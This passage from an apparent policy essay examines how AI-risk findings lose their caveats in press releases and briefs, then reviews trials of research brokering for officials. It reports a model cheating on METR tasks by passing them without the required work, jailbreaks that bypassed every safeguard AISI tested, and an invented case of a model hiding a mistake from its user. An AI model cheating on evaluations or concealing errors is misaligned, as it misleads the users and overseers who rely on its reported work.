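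Most headlines also left out the uncertainty, including PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026) and ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), which ran on the same AP report that WSOC-TV carried. The next day, Woollacott's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026) gave AISI's view without the uncertainty in the body of the article too. Polish Express, a Polish-language outlet, departed furthest from the source, reporting in *Burnham apeluje o globalne działania dotyczące AI. Sytuacja jest alarmująca* that Burnham's advisers think the technology is close to escaping human control.

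| Version | Wording | What became of "highly uncertain" |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from AISI | "We believe, though remain highly uncertain" | Stated |
| Burnham to the committee | He read out the same words | Stated |
| Prime Minister's Office | "approaching a dangerous tipping point" | Gone |
| WSOC-TV, from AP | AISI "believes, though is not certain" | Weakened |
| ABC News, headline | "at an AI tipping point" | Gone |
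| The Straits Times, headline | "AI could outpace human control" | Gone, except for "could" |
| Woollacott, headline | "AI could soon operate without human control" | Gone, except for "could", with "soon" added |
| Polish Express | AI is close to escaping human control | Gone, and the claim is stronger |

Some later versions of the warning were more hedged than earlier ones. Burnham's public remarks were more faithful to AISI than his own office's press release, and Reuters and AP both kept some form of the hedge after the release had dropped it. Reporters who heard Burnham or read the letter could put back what the release left out.

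Small changes in wording altered the meaning. A forecaster who is 95% sure is "not certain", but she is not highly uncertain either. Several headlines kept "could", but that word can mean a 1% chance or a 90% chance. Woollacott's headline described a different problem, because a company may be unable to oversee its AI properly long before that AI operates without any human control.

A second sentence in the letter is just as easy to distort. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that "there is no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques will be good enough for much more powerful AI. This means nobody has shown that the techniques will work, but a hurried reader could take it as a finding that they will fail, which would need its own evidence.

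The letter also had caveats that barely reached the English-language coverage. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, AISI acknowledged that it did not know when AI development would speed up or by how much. It said that shortages of computing power and training data could slow development, as could AI systems' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the letter's figures came from the developers' own internal estimates, including one that Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work in 26% of the company's research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. An official who isn't told that the company measured its own product may take the figure for a government measurement and not know to ask for an independent check.

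The release combined the warning with news of an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which had forced some of the department's services offline the week before. The Prime Minister's Office reported Burnham's view that, while investigations continued, the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" that AI tools had enabled it. AP reported that he disclosed it was "enabled using AI tools". Even if AI tools did enable the attack, criminals using AI are a different problem from AI that people can't control. An official who read about both on one page could easily treat the attack as evidence for the letter's main claim.

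The missing words could affect which policies an official supports, even though high uncertainty is no reason to ignore a serious danger. Burnham called for international agreement on human control, openness from developers, independent checks and keeping AI away from bad actors. Openness and independent checks make sense under high uncertainty because they produce the evidence that AISI lacks. A ban on new models would need a stronger case, and an official who had seen only the headlines might think AISI had made that case.

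The hedge also protects AISI's credibility. If 2027 passes without a sharp acceleration, readers of the letter will know that AISI's directors allowed for that, but people who saw only the headlines may conclude that the institute got a prediction wrong and take its next warning less seriously.

### Three values for one model

METR, a non-profit evaluator, measures how well a model works on its own by its *time horizon*. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. A model cheats when it passes a task without doing the work the task was meant to require. Counting these runs as failures gives a lower estimate than counting them as successes,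 and METR called none of the three values robust.

Suppose a department requires extra supervision for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours (one working week), and an adviser has room to report only one number.

| Value in the brief | In working time | What the official concludes |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | About a day and a half | The model is well below the limit |
| 71 hours | Nearly nine days | The model is over the limit |
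| More than 270 hours | Nearly seven weeks or longer | The model is far over the limit |

Each brief would give the official a real METR figure, and each would mislead her. The three figures come from different scoring rules, so the middle one isn't the most likely to be true just because it looks like a compromise.

The gap is also very large by the standards of AI progress. The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At the rate the UN panel cited, one doubling every four to seven months, AI systems would take about 18 to 32 months to improve that much. An adviser who picks a scoring rule without mentioning it can therefore make AI systems seem that many months more or less advanced to the official.

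The right way to score cheating depends on the decision. An office manager who wants work done properly should count it as failure, since a model that cheats leaves the work undone. A security official may care more about how resourceful the model is when a rule blocks it, so the cheating is part of her evidence. Although the cheating can't be seen in any of the three numbers, it may be the main finding for alignment researchers, because the model was not doing what its users intended.

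A better brief would be only slightly longer: "METR could not measure this model reliably because the model cheated on some tasks. Depending on how METR counts those runs, the estimate ranges from 11 hours to more than 270." The official can't apply her 40-hour limit to that range, but she learns that the limit needs a rule about cheating and that the model may need supervision for a reason the limit doesn't cover.

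A shortened result can keep its range, though often not in the most prominent place. METR later studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) first describes the result as "on the order of a 2x speedup", then gives METR's interval of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate of progress and notes the wide uncertainty. A year's progress at the earlier rate would take about nine months at the low end of that interval and four at the high end. A reader who stopped after the opening would see only the 2x figure, which implies six months.

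### Improving and still vulnerable

AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, lost little accuracy when the government summarised it, but the emphasis changed. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, announced that safeguards were improving. As evidence, it said that the time AISI's testers needed to find a *universal jailbreak*, a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The release also acknowledged that every system AISI tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, but it did so in the "While" clause of a sentence that ended "huge strides are being made".

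Coverage in the trade press was even more positive. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* put the improvement in the headline, standfirst and first sentence. It did not mention the universal vulnerability until the sixth paragraph, after three paragraphs quoting the AI minister.

Both findings are true, and they matter for different decisions. An official who wants to know whether AISI's work with developers is worth its cost should look at the trend, which is encouraging. An official deciding whether to give a model access to dangerous information needs to know that a determined attacker could still get through. A 40-fold increase from ten minutes is less than seven hours, which may stop a casual attacker but not a criminal gang. Anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can also share it, which saves later attackers those hours.

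A release saying "AISI breaks into every AI system it tests" would have been equally accurate and equally one-sided. A reader could have concluded that safeguards were pointless, even though they had made attacks much slower. A summary with one main point leaves out either the progress or the present level of danger, so both should go in the same sentence: "Safeguards take much longer to break than they used to, but AISI still broke all of them."

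Other details changed as well. The department said that the duration of "some" cyber tasks that AI systems could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months, but Computer Weekly dropped "some". It also strengthened the department's criticism that protection "still varies across companies" by writing that it varies "wildly". A writer may make such changes only to keep a sentence brisk.

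The department's release kept the important caveat that AISI's results came from controlled tests and were neither a prediction nor an assessment of risks in real use. But its figures went out of date. By December 2026, Woollacott reports, the doubling time for cyber tasks had fallen from eight months to under five, which raises growth over a year from almost threefold to more than fivefold. An official who relied on the old release would be preparing for much slower change than was under way.

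### Where exaggeration starts

Scientists often blame journalists for exaggerating their findings. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) examined whether the exaggeration starts in university press releases. They compared the strength of claims in 462 press releases on health research from 20 leading British universities, the original papers, and 668 news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it was stronger than the paper's own.

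| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, if the press release did | News stories that contained it, if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers stronger than the paper's | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A claim of cause and effect from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| A claim about people from research on animals | 36% | 86% | 10% |

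More than a third of the press releases went beyond the research in at least one of these ways, and the news stories based on them usually did too. Exaggerated releases didn't clearly get more coverage. The study was observational, so it can't establish that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, since everyone who writes about certain findings may be inclined to exaggerate them. The study also measured exaggeration against each paper, though scientists can exaggerate in papers too.

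*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019), a later trial by some of the same researchers, tested the cause directly. The researchers randomly assigned 312 press releases from nine press offices to four groups. In the first, they matched the headline and main claims to the strength of the evidence. In the second, they added an explicit caution about inferring cause and effect. The third group received both changes and the fourth received neither.

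The random assignment made only a small difference, partly because press offices did not always accept the edits. News headlines matched the evidence for 56% of stories in the groups assigned to matched claims, against 52% in the others. The difference was larger when the researchers compared the releases as issued, with headlines matching the evidence in 60% of cases if the release did and 32% if it didn't. When a release had an explicit caution, about 20% of news stories repeated it, and almost none had one otherwise. The comparison of issued releases is weaker evidence than the random assignment, because careful press offices may also deal with careful journalists. The researchers found no sign that accurate claims reduced news coverage.

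These studies concern health news, and a private brief to a minister doesn't pass through a newspaper. But ministers read newspapers, and an adviser writing a brief faces the same choices as a press officer. The difference between 60% and 20% suggests that caution is more likely to be kept in retelling if it is part of the main claim than if a bold claim is followed by a separate warning, which the next writer can delete without changing the rest. For example, the uncertainty in "AI systems may become harder to control, but AISI is highly uncertain" is harder to drop than if it came two paragraphs later.

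### Can readers use a caveat?

Keeping a caveat achieves little if the official misunderstands it. The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, gives its probability words fixed meanings, so that "very likely" means a chance of more than 90% and "very unlikely" less than 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the probabilities the writers intended. The volunteers' estimates differed considerably from the official meanings, even when they could look those meanings up. The size of the differences was related to the volunteers' existing views on climate change.

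Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) repeated the work in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. Readers consistently took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they read "very likely" as less likely than it was meant to be, and "very unlikely" as more likely. Putting the numerical range next to the word in the same sentence brought readers' estimates closer to the official meaning and made them depend less on readers' own views, but some misunderstanding remained.

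A misreading of this size can change a decision. In a hypothetical case, a failure would cost a department £100 million, and a safeguard that prevents it costs £80 million. An adviser writes that the failure is "very likely", meaning 95%, which makes the expected loss £95 million and the safeguard worth buying. An official who takes the phrase to mean 70% calculates an expected loss of £70 million and decides against buying it.

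"Highly uncertain" is vaguer than the IPCC's terms. One reader of AISI's sentence might think of a 10% chance and another of 60%. If an institute has no basis for a number, though, any figure it gave would be falsely precise. It could instead describe what it would expect to see if it were wrong, so that officials can recognise the evidence when it comes. De Zoete and Burnikell warned, however, that clear evidence of acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way".

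The participants in these experiments were members of the public reading single sentences about climate. Officials have more practice with cautious language and can call the author. But that practice could also make them worse at interpreting it, if they have learned to treat every hedge as a formality.

Advisers may drop uncertainty because they expect to lose trust by mentioning it. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website, some participants read a plain figure, for example on unemployment or migration. Others read the same figure with a numerical range or a verbal statement that it was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly, and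 mostly when the uncertainty was in words. An adviser who gives a range such as "between 2 and 10 in 100" therefore loses very little trust, and readers in Budescu's experiments also understood this form best.

The reassurance doesn't apply to every caveat. These participants read about uncertainty in present facts, such as the number of unemployed people, whereas much of what alignment researchers tell officials concerns systems that nobody has built. Reporting disagreement among experts may also do more damage than reporting a range. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020), which covered experiments of this kind, found that ranges and other technical uncertainty generally had neutral or positive effects on audiences, while news that experts disagreed tended to have negative ones. Advisers will therefore be most tempted to leave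 out disagreement, but a minister whose opponents call their own experts will hear about it anyway, at a worse moment.

### What a one-page brief has to keep

A brief that repeated every caveat would be as long as the 40-page paper, so the adviser has to choose which to keep. A caveat has to stay if the official might decide differently without it. The brief on GPT-5.6 Sol must therefore mention cheating, because how cheating is scored determines whether the model falls above or below the 40-hour limit. It can leave out how METR fitted its curves.

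The brief should nearly always keep the caveat about scope, because officials make rules for settings where researchers have not run their tests. It should name the system and the task, and state whether anyone has tried the model in the setting that the rule covers. It should also keep the uncertainty whenever the range crosses a threshold that the official cares about. A range of 2 to 10 in 100 matters a great deal if the legal limit is 5 in 100, but hardly at all if the limit is 50. The safest way to express the uncertainty is to put a number in the same sentence as the claim.

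A summary has to keep any test conditions that could have produced or hidden the result, including who did the measuring, because a developer's figure for its own model needs a check that an outsider's may not. It also has to mention disagreement if the other side's view would lead to a different choice. One sentence on what the critics think and roughly how much of the field agrees with them is enough. AI findings also need a date, which a brief on bridges or school meals can often omit.

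The invented hospital finding can meet all of these requirements in under 100 words:

> In October, independent researchers found that one model hid a mistake from its user in 4 of 100 runs of an office task. The true rate for that task is probably between 2 and 10 in 100, so it may be above our limit of 5. The instructions put the model under pressure, and nobody has tested it on a ward, where the rate could be higher or lower. Some researchers think the model was confused rather than hiding anything, but either way the user did not learn of the mistake.

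The last sentence shows the official which disagreement she can set aside. Researchers who want to repair the model need to know whether it was confused or concealing something, but a nurse who relies on its notes needs someone to check them either way.

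## Is there evidence that brokering changes decisions?

A few experiments, mostly in public health and local government, have tested whether research, or a person who explains it, changes what governments do. Seven emails changed what some Canadian health departments did, and a 45-minute talk changed what some Brazilian mayors did, but a year of help from a knowledge broker had no clear effect on average.

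### A broker against seven emails

Dobbins, Hanna and colleagues (2009), in *A randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of knowledge translation and exchange*, compared three ways of giving Canada's public health departments research on how to help children keep a healthy weight. They invited all 141 departments, and 108 took part.

The researchers randomly assigned 36 departments to each of three groups for 2005. The first group could search an online registry that held seven good reviews of the research, with short summaries. The second had the registry and received seven weekly emails, each linking to one of the reviews. The third had both of these and a knowledge broker, who contacted each department at least once a month, offered it a visit and a workshop, and helped staff apply the research to their plans.

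The main outcome was an official's own rating, from 1 to 7, of how much research had mattered in a recent decision. Ratings rose in all three groups, with no significant difference between them. The researchers also counted how many of 11 well-supported practices each department used, such as setting goals with individuals or urging schools to offer more physical education. The averages below come from their statistical model.

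| Group | Practices before | Practices after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | 6.50 | 6.22 | −0.28 |
| Registry and emails | 5.49 | 6.88 | +1.39 |
| Registry, emails and broker | 6.53 | 6.06 | −0.47 |

Only the email group improved significantly. It also started about one practice behind the others, so it might have caught up a little without any emails.

The broker's result is strange because her departments received the same emails as the email group, so they should have done about as well even if she had no effect. Dobbins and colleagues suggest that the extra help may have diluted the message, or that training staff to find and judge research delayed their decisions until after the final survey. Chance may also have played a part. Compared with the registry alone, the broker's true effect could plausibly have ranged from 1.5 fewer practices to 1.1 more.

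The trial also tested only two brokers. One worked full-time and served all 30 English-speaking departments in her group, which left her about eight working days a year for each. The other worked part-time and served the six French-speaking departments. About 15% of the departments did not engage with their broker. A more talented broker, or one with fewer departments, might have done better.

The averages combine departments that responded differently. Where staff said their department placed relatively little value on research, the broker group improved most. In departments that staff said valued research highly, the email group improved most and the broker group got worse. Staff who already use research may only need to be sent the right review, while those who don't may need someone to show them how to use it. This evidence is tentative because the differences were no longer significant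 when the researchers considered several features of the departments at once.

Few other trials can settle the question. *The effectiveness of knowledge translation strategies used in public health*, a systematic review, included five randomized trials that measured changes in practice, and only the one by Dobbins and colleagues found a significant difference between groups. Many Canadian organizations had hired brokers anyway, on what Dobbins and colleagues call little more than anecdotal evidence. *Building capacity for evidence-informed decision making in Canadian public health* (Dobbins, Traynor and Greco, 2015) reports later case studies of three departments, in which a broker's work was tailored to each one. Tailoring addresses the problem that a standard service suits only some departments, but case studies can't establish what the departments would have done without the broker.

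### A talk for Brazilian mayors

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested a much simpler approach with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, a nonpartisan body that trains mayors and represents them in national politics. The researchers randomly selected 881 of the 1,818 mayors at its 2016 convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter explained the letters and the trials in which the letters had increased payments, and gave the mayors a printed brief. About 38% of the invited mayors attended.

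The researchers asked municipal officials 15 to 24 months later whether they were sending such letters. In the group without invitations, 32% were. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points. The effect of an invitation was smaller because most invited mayors didn't attend. If the invitation had no effect on those mayors, it raised adoption by roughly 4 percentage points overall, or one extra municipality for every 26 invitations.

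It is less certain that the research persuaded the mayors. They might have acted because they learned that the letters existed, or because the session got them thinking about taxes. Hjort and colleagues reply that a third of the other municipalities already used the letters, and that the session did not increase the use of another common policy, financial incentives to pay on time. But they can't rule out that a recommendation without the research would have worked equally well. If so, the same session could have spread a bad policy just as effectively.

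A separate experiment with 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, is somewhat reassuring. Hjort and colleagues asked them to predict the effect of a programme for young children, then offered to sell them the result of a real study. On average the officials gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 to see it, and they paid more for larger studies. Those who saw a result moved their predictions towards it, although about a quarter did not change theirs.

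The officials paid no more for a study from a country about as rich as Brazil than for one from the United States. Officials who read about AI may similarly ask how many runs a test included but not whether its conditions resembled those in which they plan to use the model.

### Matching researchers with Congress

The Research-to-Policy Collaboration, an American programme, acts as a linkage agent. It asks legislators' offices what evidence they need, prepares a network of researchers to respond quickly, and then helps the two sides keep working together (Green, Crowley and Scott, 2019, in *Proceedings from the 12th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*). In a pilot, it matched researchers with ten congressional offices, which made 79 requests for briefs, speakers and other help on child and youth policy, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*.

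By 2019, Crowley's team was running a larger randomized trial in Congress. *Shifting the paradigm* reports that the trial affected the use of research evidence in legislation, and claims that no experiment had previously proved such a solution effective. That claim is too strong, because a randomized test had already found the Canadian emails effective on one outcome.

The trial's evidence about decisions depends on how the team measured research use. Long, Green and colleagues (2020), in *Proceedings from the 13th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, describe two tools for measuring it in Congress, a survey given to 80 congressional staff and a method of coding the text of bills. A bill may cite research that did not shape it, because legislators can settle on a proposal first and look for support afterwards. Most bills also never become law.

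The same doubt applies to *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, a randomized trial that sent state legislators and their staff up to 75 emails with research summaries in the year from March 2020. The trial measured the use of research in public discourse, and legislators who quote more research don't necessarily vote differently.

### When cities ignore their own experiments

Officials often fail to act even on evidence they helped to produce. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomized trials that 30 US cities ran with the Behavioural Insights Team, which uses behavioural science to improve public services. In each trial, city staff and the team's scientists designed a letter or online message, such as a simpler notice about unpaid traffic fines, and tested it on the city's residents. These messages raised the share of people who did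 what the city wanted by an average of 1.9 percentage points, from a baseline of 15%.

The cities had local evidence, a cheap action to take and a specialist to work with, which is nearly everything a broker could offer them. Two to six years later, they were using the tested message in only 27% of cases.

| Kind of trial | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| The message appeared to make things worse | 25% |
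| The message appeared to help, but not significantly | 25% |
| The message helped significantly | 30% |
| The city employee who worked on the trial had left | 19% |
| That employee still worked for the city | 33% |
| The city had not sent a similar message before | 12% |
| The city already sent such a message | 67% |

Whether a message worked made little difference to whether a city kept it, but cities were 55 percentage points more likely to keep a message if they had already been sending something similar. DellaVigna and colleagues had asked academics and behavioural specialists to predict this gap, and the forecasters expected 11 points.

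The researchers attribute the gap to organizational inertia. Sending a new letter regularly requires somebody to set up the mailing, find staff for it and persuade a manager that it matters, while improving an existing letter only requires changing the wording. The gap was similar for online messages, so the cost of postage wasn't the main obstacle. City employees said it would help most if their leaders made adoption a priority, and they rated stronger evidence among the least useful kinds of help.

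The researchers didn't randomly choose which cities already had a letter, so departments with one may have cared more about the problem. But the gap remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city and accounted for other differences. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that the cities got only a third of the improvement they would have had by adopting every message that worked.

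### Why the results differ

The amount of contact explains little of the difference in results. The Canadian broker spent a year with her departments and had the weakest average result, whereas the Brazilian presenter met each mayor only once and had a stronger one.

The requested action probably matters more. The mayors heard about one inexpensive letter and had the power to order it. The Canadian officials received research on 11 practices and generally had to recommend a programme to senior managers before anything happened. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the evidence was more persuasive in municipalities that already sent taxpayers some kind of message, though they say another model could explain the pattern.

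Timing is another likely reason. The Australian officials often complained about it, and *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers*, a systematic review, notes that officials may have only weeks or months to push for a measure. The congressional programme dealt with this by asking offices what they needed, while the Canadian emails arrived weekly whether or not a department had a decision to make.

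Officials' existing interest in research also affects who benefits. The 10-point effect in Brazil applies to mayors who chose to spend 45 minutes on research when they could have been meeting other politicians, so it might be smaller among mayors who stayed away. The Canadian results suggest that less interested officials need a different kind of help, not just more help. But nobody has varied these four factors one at a time, and the experiments differ in many other ways.

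### Relationships and AI policy

*Troubling translation* (Oduro, Marwick and colleagues, 2025) argues that telling researchers to "translate" their work overlooks how policy is made. The paper is about *sociotechnical* research, which studies a technology together with the people and institutions that use it. From two case studies, it concludes that such research enters AI governance through meaningful relationships, not just translation.

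Three of the four researchers were at Data & Society, an American research institute with a stake in this conclusion. The institute runs a network of more than 500 scholars, practitioners and government leaders who build "trust-based relationships", according to its *Public Technology Leadership Collaborative*. Charley Johnson, one of the four, previously led the network, according to his Data & Society profile, *Charley Johnson*. Their experience makes them well placed to describe how relationships work, but two cases can't show how many similar relationships achieved nothing, or whether a good brief would have been enough.

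Evidence from other fields only partly supports the idea that the use of research depends on people. US cities were more likely to adopt a tested message if the employee who had worked on it was still there. But the Canadian broker deliberately built trusting relationships, and these seem to have helped only where interest in research was low. Relationships may be most useful for getting a first hearing from officials who would otherwise ignore the research.

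*Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) offers a different explanation for influence in AI policy. Its summary of a discussion among researchers attributes the AI safety community's success to proposing practical, incremental steps, such as expanding existing testing standards, instead of sweeping new regulation. This explanation closely resembles what happened in the US cities, but it is an opinion, and the discussion did not compare modest proposals with bold ones. Governments may also accept modest proposals because those proposals change little.

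An experiment on AI briefings could separate these explanations by giving some officials a relationship with a broker and others only a brief. DellaVigna and colleagues' survey of earlier research includes one study of teaching officials about AI, in which Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2022) looked at AI training for 301 deputy ministers in Pakistan. They measured support for AI in policy, which is different from understanding its risks, and DellaVigna and colleagues class the study with research on hypothetical adoption.

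### How far the evidence carries over

The researchers in Canada and Brazil could count adoption as success because earlier studies had measured the benefits of the practices and the letters. Many alignment findings identify a problem without a proven remedy, so a broker who persuades a hospital to adopt a safeguard may have changed the hospital's decision without improving it. This is worrying because the US cities kept ineffective messages almost as often as effective ones. If AI officials behave similarly, a persuasive broker could spread weak findings as easily as strong ones.

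Mistakes in AI regulation can also be harder to reverse. A mayor who regrets a reminder letter can stop sending it next month, but a regulator who bans a useful model may deprive patients of it for years, and one who permits a dangerous model may be unable to undo the harm. Regulators therefore have good reason to demand more evidence than the mayor did, but evidence about systems that don't exist yet is hard to get. Tax letters also have no industry lobbying against them. A 10-point effect from a single talk is therefore probably too much to expect for a serious AI rule.

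The same brief could affect readers differently depending on their politics. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) tested materials on childhood trauma and mental health with US state legislators and found that the effects on engagement differed by party (*Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*). A broker who tests an AI brief only on sympathetic officials could miss such differences.

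Inertia is more likely to carry over, because it comes from how offices work, not from the subject of the letter. A hospital that already asks suppliers about data protection can add a question about hidden mistakes to the same form, but a new inspection team needs staff, money and a senior supporter. If AI risks require new institutions, inertia will make them hard to create, but that doesn't justify settling for another question on a form.

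The difference between the Canadian departments may also apply in AI policy. Staff at a government AI institute already read evaluations and probably just need the right one at the right time. A hospital's purchasing office may never have used an evaluation, so a broker could help more there.

### A feasible trial

A useful trial could study hospitals, councils and other public bodies that buy AI tools, because there are too few national AI regulators for a conventional one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 32% to 42%, like the one in Brazil, researchers would need about 365 bodies in each group.

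A more affordable version could recruit 600 bodies that expect to buy or renew an AI tool within a year and randomly assign 200 to each group. That would be enough to detect a difference of about 14 percentage points.

| Group | What the official receives |
|---|---|
| Library | Access to published evaluations of the model behind the tool |
| Brief | The same access, and a one-page brief in the month before she writes the contract |
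| Broker | The same access and brief, and a broker who helps her define the question and stays available until she signs |

The brief would set out options such as buying the tool as it is, requiring staff to check its work, or asking the supplier for another test. To match the Canadian workload, the trial would need about seven full-time brokers. Having seven would also keep the result from depending on one person's skill.

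The main outcome would be whether a body's signed contract dealt with the risk described in the brief, as judged by readers who didn't know which group the body belonged to. Eighteen months later, researchers would visit a random sample of the bodies to see whether staff followed the contract. This would be more reliable than asking officials how much they had used research.

The trial also has to distinguish officials who understand the evidence from those who have only become more cautious. Each official could judge eight short cases based on real evaluations. Four would involve findings that independent teams had replicated in realistic conditions, and the other four would involve findings that rest on one artificial test. Researchers who disagree about alignment would have to agree beforehand on which cases belong in each group.

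Suppose officials in the library group choose an expensive safeguard in 40% of cases where the evidence is strong and 30% of cases where it is weak. If the broker group chooses it in 60% and 50%, the brokers have made officials more cautious but no better at telling strong evidence from weak. If the figures are 60% and 25%, the brokers have helped officials tell the difference.

Part of the trial could deal with future systems. Before signing, each official would write down what her organization would do if the supplier's next model failed a particular test. Developers replace their models often, so many organizations would face that decision within 18 months, and researchers could compare their actions with their promises. Planning for next year's model is easier than planning for a system far more capable than people, but the official would still be planning for a model nobody had tested.

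If a danger were urgent, it would be wrong to withhold a warning from the library group, which makes up a third of the bodies. The researchers would have to send any urgent finding to everyone at once and exclude that finding from the trial. Groups without a broker could have one when the trial ended.

National ministries would need another design. Williamson (2015), in *Proceedings of the 3rd Biennial Conference of the Society for Implementation Research*, describes SPIRIT, a *stepped-wedge* trial with six health policy agencies in Sydney. In this design, every agency eventually gets the programme, but in random order, so agencies still waiting serve as a comparison. Early findings were that the agencies valued research and took an active part, even though the trial demanded a lot of them. Six ministries could test brokers for AI research in the same way, but with so few ministries, an election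 or a serious AI accident could easily affect their decisions more than the brokers did.
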